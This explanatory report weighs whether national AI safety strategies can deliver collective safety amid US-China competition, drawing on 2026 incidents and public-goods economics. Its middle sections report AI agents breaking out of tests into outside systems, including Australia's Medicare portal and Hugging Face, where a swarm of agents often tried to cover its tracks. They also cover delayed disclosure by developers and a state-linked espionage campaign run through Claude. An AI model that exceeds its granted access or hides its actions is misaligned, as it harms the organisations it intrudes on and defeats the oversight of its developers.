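# Can national AI safety strategies achieve collective safety under competitive pressure?

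## What would a national AI safety strategy have to achieve?

A national AI safety strategy consists of the measures a state takes by itself against the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). It may include laws on how companies build and sell AI systems, public bodies that test those systems, security rules on who may use them, export controls on the computer chips they depend on, and defences for banks, power grids and other likely targets. Governments also discuss AI with one another at summits and in the United Nations, but the rules that companies must follow are set by national governments or, in Europe, also by the European Union (EU).

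The largest dangers come mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which few companies build. According to Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, these companies and their main suppliers are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, which together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Other countries are exposed to systems built by foreign companies, and it is unclear how much their own measures can protect them. The United States and China have a different problem, because each wants to be careful but also to stay ahead of the other.

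### What states do by themselves

American policy includes examples of almost every instrument. AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, though some now have other names. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May to let the centre examine new models before release for cybersecurity risks, misuse and other threats to national security.

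In June the US government used a security rule to suspend foreign citizens' access to Mythos and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and restored it some weeks later, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a Chinese-language news report from November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened export controls to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new limits extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities.

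Governments combine these instruments in very different ways. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

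China relies more on prior approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could sway public opinion.

The EU's 27 member states legislate on AI as a single bloc. Their AI Act, finalised in 2024, comes with €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, and most major AI companies have also agreed to follow a non-binding Code of Practice on transparency, safety and security. The United Kingdom has focused on testing, and in 2023 it committed £100 million over two years to an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Chatham House, the source for both sums, says the major private laboratories spend more than the British sum in a week.

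### Safety at home and collective safety

Collective safety is a low probability of catastrophe for all countries together, whichever country's system would cause it. A government achieves the narrower aim of domestic safety when AI does little harm on its territory. Suppose one country inspects every model its companies build and has never had a serious accident, while its neighbour inspects nothing. The first country's residents are still exposed to whatever the neighbour's laboratories release, and so is everyone else.

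A measure can also serve the narrower aim and add nothing to the wider one. When an American bank repairs its software, it protects its own customers but not those of a bank in Lagos. Attackers who find American banks well defended might even turn to the one in Lagos. Inspecting laboratories serves both aims, at least where the laboratories are important ones. If the United States prevents one of its companies from releasing a model that could start a pandemic, people in Lagos benefit as much as people in New York. The same inspection regime would have much less to inspect in a country without a frontier developer.

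How far the two aims diverge depends on the danger. A transboundary risk arises in one country and can harm people in others. A species-level risk, such as extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI, threatens humanity as a whole. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, chart AI risks by scope, from single individuals to the whole world, and by severity, from effects that people can easily mitigate to death or irrecoverable damage. Their chart includes privacy breaches, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They worry most about risks that are both global and extreme, and concentrate on the use of AI to make weapons,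 such as novel pathogens, and on loss of control.

Species-level risks are a minority of transboundary risks. After a foreign cyberattack shuts down a country's hospitals, that country can rebuild, retaliate or seek compensation, and other countries can learn from the attack. Nobody can recover from extinction or learn from it afterwards, so a strategy for responding after the event can help against cyberattacks but not against extinction.

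### The argument against purely national strategies

Critics of purely national strategies rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Some AI dangers cross borders.
2. The least careful developer can cause them.
3. Precautions cost speed.
4. States fear falling behind.
5. Therefore national strategies fail.

The claim that some dangers cross borders is the least contested of the four premises. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that governments can manage many AI issues locally or nationally, but argue that a few, including engineered pandemics and cyberweapons that disrupt infrastructure worldwide, are too much for any one government to manage alone. Even officials who distrust international rules seem to accept this premise. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use against others.

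Who counts as "the least careful developer" depends on how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect AI to enable more actors to do severe harm, from rogue states and terrorist groups to organisations that are merely incautious. If only frontier models can cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer is one of a handful of companies, and the governments of two countries could in principle supervise nearly all of them. If a model somewhat behind the frontier is enough, the problem is much larger, because many such models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model. Once people abroad have copies, the government of the country where the model was developed cannot recall them.

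The safety-performance trade-off is researchers' term for the assumption that precautions slow development. In its simplest form, testing a model delays its release. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had refused to sign the earlier draft because, as Newsday quotes him, he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

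Not everyone accepts that safety and speed conflict to this degree. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, points out in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that companies innovate in safety and security too. Bessent has told Congress that the administration can pursue safeguards and "the optimal growth rate" at the same time. The premise that safety and speed conflict requires only that precautions set a company back enough to matter in a close race. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between precautions. A month of testing delays a company by at most a month, and by less if it does other work in the meantime, whereas a ban on a whole training method could lose it the lead.

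Public remarks on both sides show a fear of falling behind. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. The same report quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Chinese think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, as saying, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Each man cites the other side's ambitions as the reason for his own country's haste. Chatham House attributes the intensity of the contest to the hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, would give the winner an advantage that rivals could not match.

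Smaller powers have different fears. Chatham House finds that the EU has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness" because of industry pressure and worry about an American backlash, that the British government has put US investment ahead of the regulation it had promised, and that many poorer countries give priority to access to computing power. A government that worries about investment may be easier to reassure than one that expects a military defeat, so it is a mistake to treat the fear of falling behind as the same pressure in every state.

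Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow as it stands. The premises imply that some danger remains whatever a careful state does, and that every state has a reason to be less careful than it would like. They do not establish how much danger remains or how often governments give in to the pressure. This gap is easy to miss because "fail" can mean at least three things.

### Insufficient, futile or counterproductive

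A national strategy is insufficient if it lowers the danger but not enough for collective safety, futile if it changes nothing, and counterproductive if it raises the danger. In each case the comparison is with the same world without the strategy, not with the world before AI or with an ideal treaty.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10 per cent without any national measures, and that collective safety means a chance of 1 per cent or less. A national strategy that lowered the chance to 6 per cent would be insufficient but still extremely valuable. One that left it at 10 per cent would be futile, and its budget would be better spent elsewhere. One that raised it to 12 per cent would be counterproductive, and the state should abandon it even if no treaty were likely.

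The claims that national strategies are insufficient, futile or counterproductive each need their own evidence. Suppose a developer in a country without rules releases a model that causes a disaster abroad. This would show that other countries' strategies were insufficient, but not that they were futile, since there might have been more disasters without them. Or suppose a government weakens its safety law under commercial pressure. The law does less than before, but it may still do something, and the change doesn't suggest that the law made anyone more reckless. To show that a measure is counterproductive, one has to trace how it increased the danger, for example by showing that an export ban led a rival to abandon its own testing in order to catch up.

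American chip controls show how hard it can be to tell whether a policy reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States still lets Nvidia sell them under licence, because they were building their own supply. He added that they were probably many years behind. Supporters of the controls can conclude that China has slowed down, while opponents can answer that it is acquiring an industry that Washington will be unable to restrict later. Both may be right, and the number of chip orders doesn't show whether the risk has gone up or down.

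The premises also support the three readings to different degrees. The premises that dangers cross borders and that the least careful developer can cause them are enough to support "insufficient". "Futile" also requires the competitive premises in a strong form, in which pressure removes practically all the precautions a state would otherwise take, or other developers cancel out the effect of those that remain. "Counterproductive" requires a further premise, that national strategies sharpen the race. This is more plausible for some instruments than for others, since a rival may well see an export ban as a threat but is less likely to see a testing institute as one. A single country's strategy can therefore be insufficient in one part and counterproductive in another.

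### Who takes which side

Cass-Beggs and colleagues make the most direct case that national policy is not enough. They argue that because the gravest risks cross borders, governments may be unable to protect their own citizens unless they cooperate with others. They propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets common aims and leaves the details to later protocols. Under their safety protocol, low-risk AI would need no international rules, while countries would license higher-risk systems to common standards, confine very high-risk work to a joint international laboratory, and prohibit extreme-risk systems until sufficient safeguards exist. A core group of countries could begin, but the protocol should eventually apply to every country.

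Chatham House shares the concern about common risks but is much more pessimistic about the remedy. It expects that durable governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, has spoken in general terms of the need to improve AI governance together. World Journal reports him as saying that cooperation may not solve every challenge, but no challenge can be solved without it.

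The opposing view is that a leading state's strength is the best protection. Its most consistent advocate is Bessent, who also manages the administration's AI relations with China. He calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a House committee in September that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". He also thinks the lead gives the United States influence. In May he doubted that there would be any talks with China if China were ahead, and said that the United States would set best practices and then spread them worldwide.

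Trump holds a similar view but puts more emphasis on freedom from outside rules. In November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (Since September 2026, his administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability.) He has also told CBS that he does not oppose guardrails, provided they do not leave the United States behind China.

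Both he and Bessent accept some contact with Beijing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Some American critics belong to neither group because they want stricter measures at home. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, goes further and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. An act of Congress would not bind a laboratory in China, so her proposal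 would amount to a unilateral pause unless Beijing did the same.

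## Which AI dangers cross borders whatever a country does at home?

Many AI harms stay within one country. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used an automated calculation to estimate welfare recipients' past incomes and demanded money that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe. Because everyone involved lived under the same government, Australians could fight the scheme through their own courts, press and parliament, and a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) later investigated it. The remedy was slow and remains incomplete. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the national auditor found that Services Australia, which runs welfare payments and public health insurance, had not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching. Australia can still carry them out without help from other countries.

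Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count biased hiring and lending decisions and self-driving car crashes among the harms limited to particular people or communities. A foreign company may have built the software, but a local employer, bank or car owner uses it, so the government can forbid that use or make someone pay for the damage.

For collective safety, a danger crosses borders when the victims' government has no developer at home to regulate. The victims then depend partly on the rules of the country where the developer works. This can happen in five main ways: people abroad download an open-weight model, someone steals or copies a closed one, an AI agent strays into foreign computers, attackers deliberately use a foreign model, or a developer loses control of its system.

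### Models that leave their country of origin

The developer's government has nearly all the power over an open-weight model until it is published, because it can require tests or forbid publication. After that it loses almost all of this power, and the developer cannot see what people abroad do with their copies or cut off their access. A country whose residents are harmed can punish misuse on its own territory and bar local companies from offering the model, but it cannot reach a fraudster in a third country. How much harm the fraudster can do depends on the model's abilities, and open-weight models still lag behind the most capable models.

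A ban on publishing AI models would also harm people abroad. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models of its own. Losing such models might hurt defenders in poorer countries more than attackers.

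Closed models can cross borders through theft. The country of origin can impose security standards on developers and prosecute spies, but the countries where thieves might later use the model have no say over the developer's security. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation, describes years of staff warnings that too many people at OpenAI could read internal documents and code. OpenAI says that its shared code store does not contain its models' parameters and that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects.

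In October an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, was arrested and accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Investigators also found that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. These are accusations, and they concern the company's secrets in general. They make theft more plausible but don't show that anyone has stolen a model.

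A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without seeing its parameters. In a process called distillation, a company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires only a customer's access. The stronger model's home country can require developers to check who their customers are and limit suspicious accounts, but a copier may look much like any other heavy user, and may buy access through an intermediary. Whoever makes the copy decides which precautions to keep. A country harmed by the copy is in the same position as one harmed by an open-weight model, except that it may never learn that the copy exists.

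### Agents that break into computers abroad

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and writing programs. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

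The slow warning alarmed the government more than the damage did. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. The agency read the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, so nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government.

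Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach before the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might not have come to light otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The same article reports that OpenAI's agents reached data, some of it public, in at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the intruder.

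Better home defences would have helped. The portal was outdated, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to move to a better-protected system. Australian criminal law prohibits computer intrusion but can do less, partly because a conviction would come after the event. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a task force is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents. Laws against hacking are usually written for people who meant to break in, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did.

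Regulators of a large market can at least demand information from AI developers. Around the start of September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. The company had chosen not to disclose this. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. European law may also have a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and some of the agents in the 2026 incidents were internal prototypes.

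The break-in at Hugging Face was much larger than the one in Australia, but it is weaker evidence that AI dangers cross borders, because Hugging Face is an American company, though its founders are French. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

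After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test sessions. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents took place between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so they became public anywhere from days to more than three months later. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. The review also missed a breach from January, which Anthropic learned of only in August and disclosed on 9 September after notifying those affected, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

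The information on Google is more limited. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item, says that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It does not say who discovered this or how soon the companies learned of it. The Google and Anthropic cases show that agents can leave a test and enter other people's computers, but they cannot be counted as cross-border because the reports do not give the victims' countries. Whether a victim is abroad is mostly luck, since an agent looking for an answer does not choose servers by country.

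Organisations whose systems were entered by AI agents often learned of it from the developer. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, but outsiders have few ways to check what a company leaves out.

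The country of origin can act earlier by requiring companies to isolate their tests, monitor their agents and warn victims quickly. California is trying to enforce similar requirements. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem common to every major laboratory. The complaint also covers access to foreign government databases containing health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If California won, a court order on safer testing would also protect Australians.

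### Deliberate attacks with foreign models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Some security researchers doubted that the model had acted so independently, partly because the company published few technical details.

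Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the discovery.

If Anthropic was right about the group, the model came from the United States, the attackers worked for China and the victims could be anywhere. Chinese law could have stopped the attackers only if the Chinese government had wanted it to. The victims' governments could repair software and expel or sanction people, but they could not arrest anyone in China. Anthropic could take the most effective step, closing the accounts, because the model ran on computers it controlled. American rules can require companies to check their users and watch for such campaigns, but an attacker who loses one account can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model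 that nobody can switch off.

A model's country of origin can also cut off foreigners altogether. When Washington suspended foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models in June, honest users lost access too, including some who presumably wanted the models to defend their own networks. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might do on purpose what OpenAI's agents had done by accident.

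### Loss of control over a system built elsewhere

California says OpenAI admitted that it "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The phrase describes something less severe here than in debates about catastrophe. An agent that leaves its test environment is briefly beyond its developer's control, but OpenAI could still deactivate the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and restrict access to it.

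The country where an AI system is developed has the opportunity to prevent a permanent loss of control by forbidding the system or requiring stronger containment. Its rules would be of little use afterwards, because a system that could copy itself to computers abroad would no longer depend on its developer. Other countries could disconnect affected machines and isolate their networks. Whether that would be enough depends on how capable the system was and how early someone noticed, and the intrusions of 2026 give little reason to expect early detection.

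| Danger | What rules in the country of origin can stop | What rules in the victims' country can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Publication, but nothing once copies are abroad | Misuse at home and sale by local companies, but not use abroad |
| Stolen models | Careless security and some espionage | Nothing before the theft; some attacks afterwards |
| Models copied through their outputs | Some copying, through checks on customers | Some attacks, if the copy comes to notice |
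| Agents that stray into foreign computers | Most cases, through isolated tests and monitoring | Some intrusions, through better defences; a large market can also demand reports |
| Deliberate attacks with foreign models | Use of models that run on the developer's computers | Some attacks, through repaired software; prosecution only of attackers within reach |
| Loss of control | The building or release of the system, but little afterwards | Some spread at home, if someone notices in time |
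| Unfair automated decisions | Little, since the harm depends on local use | Nearly all, through bans, appeals and compensation |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Some defects, through safety standards | Nearly all, through approval of vehicles and liability |

A country can protect itself at least partly against most AI dangers from abroad. Good defences would have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, and would also help against a criminal with an open-weight model. But the victims' country cannot reduce the danger at its source. It has to defend every hospital and government office for as long as the danger lasts, while the country of origin may need to supervise only a few laboratories.

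Some AI dangers therefore do cross borders, and there are now real cases involving agents and deliberate attacks. The evidence is weaker for theft and copying, where the mechanism is clear but the harm to third countries is so far only inferred.

### What the incidents show about species-level risk

None of the organisations in these incidents, including the one whose statistics portal an intruder entered, suffered anything close to a catastrophe or an existential harm. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can still recover. They call a risk existential if humanity could never regain its full potential.

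Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain what an argument from one to the other would need. They distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence over the future for good. For a pathway that runs through a catastrophe, they set out a sequence:

1. AI sets a dangerous process going.
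2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows.
6. Humanity can neither preserve what it needs nor recover.

Each step needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 support the first and, on a small scale, the second. Intervention worked at Hugging Face, and the Medicare portal could simply be taken offline. Cross-border reach makes the third step somewhat easier to imagine, but 100 separate notifications do not show that one failure spread through 100 organisations.

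The agents' behaviour is more relevant to species-level risk than the damage they did. According to CNA, investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack as a coordinated swarm and often tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI says its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Anthropic found that, in its own cases, the model acted recklessly and tended to discount evidence that it was on the live internet. On these accounts, the systems were not seeking power for its own sake. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor consciousness, and that a system pursuing a narrow goal may still find it useful to gain resources or stay in operation.

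The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 governments, concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously for longer. This was before the summer's incidents became known. The report also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. Anthropic's incidents point to the opposite error, in which a model mistakes the real world for a test and does real damage.

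Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The report describes some who find it implausible and others who consider it likely, or at least serious enough to deserve attention now. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 people several versions of the question. The median answer to most versions was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The figures show that the worry is common in the field, but they are a poor measure of the risk, because the researchers answered in 2023 and knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting catastrophes.

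Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that such scenarios assume people will give great power to a system that has never proved itself in less important tasks, which companies have good commercial reasons not to do. Sienicki and Sienicki take extinction seriously and analyse it at length, but they agree that many scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated, and they decline to estimate how likely extinction is.

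Events in 2026 offer some support to both camps. The failures appeared early, in tests, and the companies reacted, with Anthropic temporarily halting some of its training. That is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal technology to improve. But the OpenAI agent took the access it needed to an Australian government server without anyone having given it that power, and the people responsible for the server did not notice. An argument that relies on people withholding power from unreliable systems is weaker if the systems can sometimes take it.

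The dispute over human extinction from AI is almost entirely about how likely it is, since extinction would affect every country. Further proof that AI agents can reach foreign computers would therefore not settle whether the danger is real. Evidence that people had tried and failed to stop an AI system would count for much more.

Gradual disempowerment may be an exception. It could happen without any attack or accident, as governments and companies hand one decision after another to AI. A country that kept people in charge of its own institutions would preserve some human influence at home, but it is uncertain how long it could do so while competing with more automated rivals.

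## When does one country's safety effort protect other countries?

Critics of purely national strategies hold that the least careful developer can cause a disaster however careful the others are. If they are right, extra care in the most careful country achieves little. How far one country's effort protects others depends largely on how the efforts of different countries combine, which economists have studied for other dangers such as epidemics and air pollution.

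A global public good is a benefit that every country receives, whether or not it has paid, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. Collective safety is such a good, because a lower chance of an AI catastrophe protects everyone. Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains that countries supply too little of these goods because each has an incentive to let the others bear the cost. A national government can overcome this problem by taxing people and regulating companies, but no world government can do the same to states. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a similar problem among companies, where a developer pays for its own precautions but cannot capture the whole benefit.

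### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor supplies, or X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount available to all. This rule applies when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest single contribution, or X = max xᵢ. This rule tends to apply when there is one overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win.

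Hirshleifer found that under-provision is milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts are summed, and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, no country can rely on a stronger neighbour, so a country that shirks also lowers its own protection. Under the best-shot rule, one success is enough, so every country can wait for another to achieve it. The weakest-link rule is therefore bad for a careful country with a careless neighbour, but it also gives the neighbour a reason to improve if it values safety enough.

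*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory when people played in turn, but people who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Governments deciding on AI precautions are probably closer to simultaneous players, because they know little about what happens inside each other's AI labs.

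Barrett applied the three rules to states. Emissions cuts are a summed effort, since a tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from. The polio vaccines were a best-shot good because a private American foundation paid for the research and health services around the world used the results. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because the whole effort can fail if one country doesn't eliminate it.

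Smallpox, the only disease Barrett could list as eradicated, shows both the promise and the difficulty of a weakest-link good. The international programme cost about $100 million over some ten years, and eradication brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries that had long been free of smallpox gained because they could stop vaccinating. But as Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, some countries could not eliminate the disease on their own, so success depended on help from others, and raising the money proved hard.

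Many goods lie between the pure types. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call them "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, and include the control of computer viruses among their examples. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution affects the result most, but the others still matter. Preventing AI disasters is probably a weaker-link good.

### Two states and one disaster

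Suppose two states each host a developer that could release a catastrophic model. The careful state prevents a release with probability 0.9 and the careless state with probability 0.4. If the world is safe only when both succeed, and their successes are independent, the chance of safety is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The table compares this with the pure weakest-link and best-shot rules and shows what happens when either state improves.

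| Probability of prevention in each state | Weakest link | Best shot | Both must succeed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Careful state improves: 0.99 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 | about 0.40 |
| Careless state improves: 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The careful state makes a large domestic improvement, cutting its own failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet where both states must succeed, this lowers the chance of disaster only from 64 per cent to about 60 per cent. The careless state lowers it further, to 55 per cent, by improving its very poor safety slightly. The careful state's extra effort helps too little when both states must succeed independently, and not at all under the pure weakest-link rule.

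The careful state's effort also becomes more valuable as the other state improves. Each percentage point the careful state gains adds only 0.4 points to the chance of safety when the careless state is at 0.4, but would add 0.95 points if the careless state were at 0.95. A careful government may therefore get more from helping or persuading its neighbour than from refining its own rules.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two governments that rely on the same flawed test may fail together. In the extreme case, the careless state fails whenever the careful one does, and the chance of safety is 0.4, the same as under the weakest-link rule. If the two never fail together, it is 0.3. No matter how their failures overlap, the chance of safety cannot exceed the careless state's 0.4.

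The number of states matters too. If ten states each had an independent 0.99 chance of preventing a release, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 0.9. But a state whose developers are too far behind to cause a catastrophe does not affect the chance of safety, however careless it is. If the careless state in the example were that far behind, the chance of safety would rise from 0.36 to 0.9, even if no state improved its rules.

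### Which AI measures work like which good

Preventing every release of a dangerous model is close to a weakest-link good, and open-weight models make it closer still. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that people can modify and redistribute these models with little oversight. Prevention therefore also depends on everyone who downloads them.

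AI differs from smallpox in the incentives facing the last country to act. The last country with smallpox had a strong incentive to eliminate it, because doing so would end the need for vaccination everywhere, including at home. The last country to restrain its AI developers might expect a commercial or military advantage from holding out, so it could be the weakest link by choice. Money and training can help a state that lacks the capacity to test models, but they do little to persuade a state that prefers not to test them.

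Barrett's discussion of bioterrorism is a closer parallel. Each country receives only a fraction of the global benefit from preventing an attack and cannot rely on others to stop one. He therefore expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Governments are already reacting to foreign AI in this way. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. Like the American banks' software repairs, such defences mainly protect those who have them.

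Warning other countries is also partly a weakest-link problem. Barrett recalls that the Chinese authorities concealed an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS while it spread abroad. International health rules at the time required them to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion had a similar effect on a much smaller scale, because Australia could not respond to an intrusion it had not been told about.

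Inventing a safety technique is the clearest best-shot good in AI. Blomquist and colleagues cite advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to do this for powerful models, others don't have to rediscover it. A single rich country can therefore do a lot for everyone's safety, even if no other country spends anything.

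A safety technique protects people only where developers use it. American researchers invented the polio vaccines, but eradicating polio also requires every country to vaccinate. A country may also work mainly on its own problems. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 per cent of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Similarly, developers that keep their models closed have little commercial reason to invent safeguards for open-weight models, although other countries may need those safeguards most.

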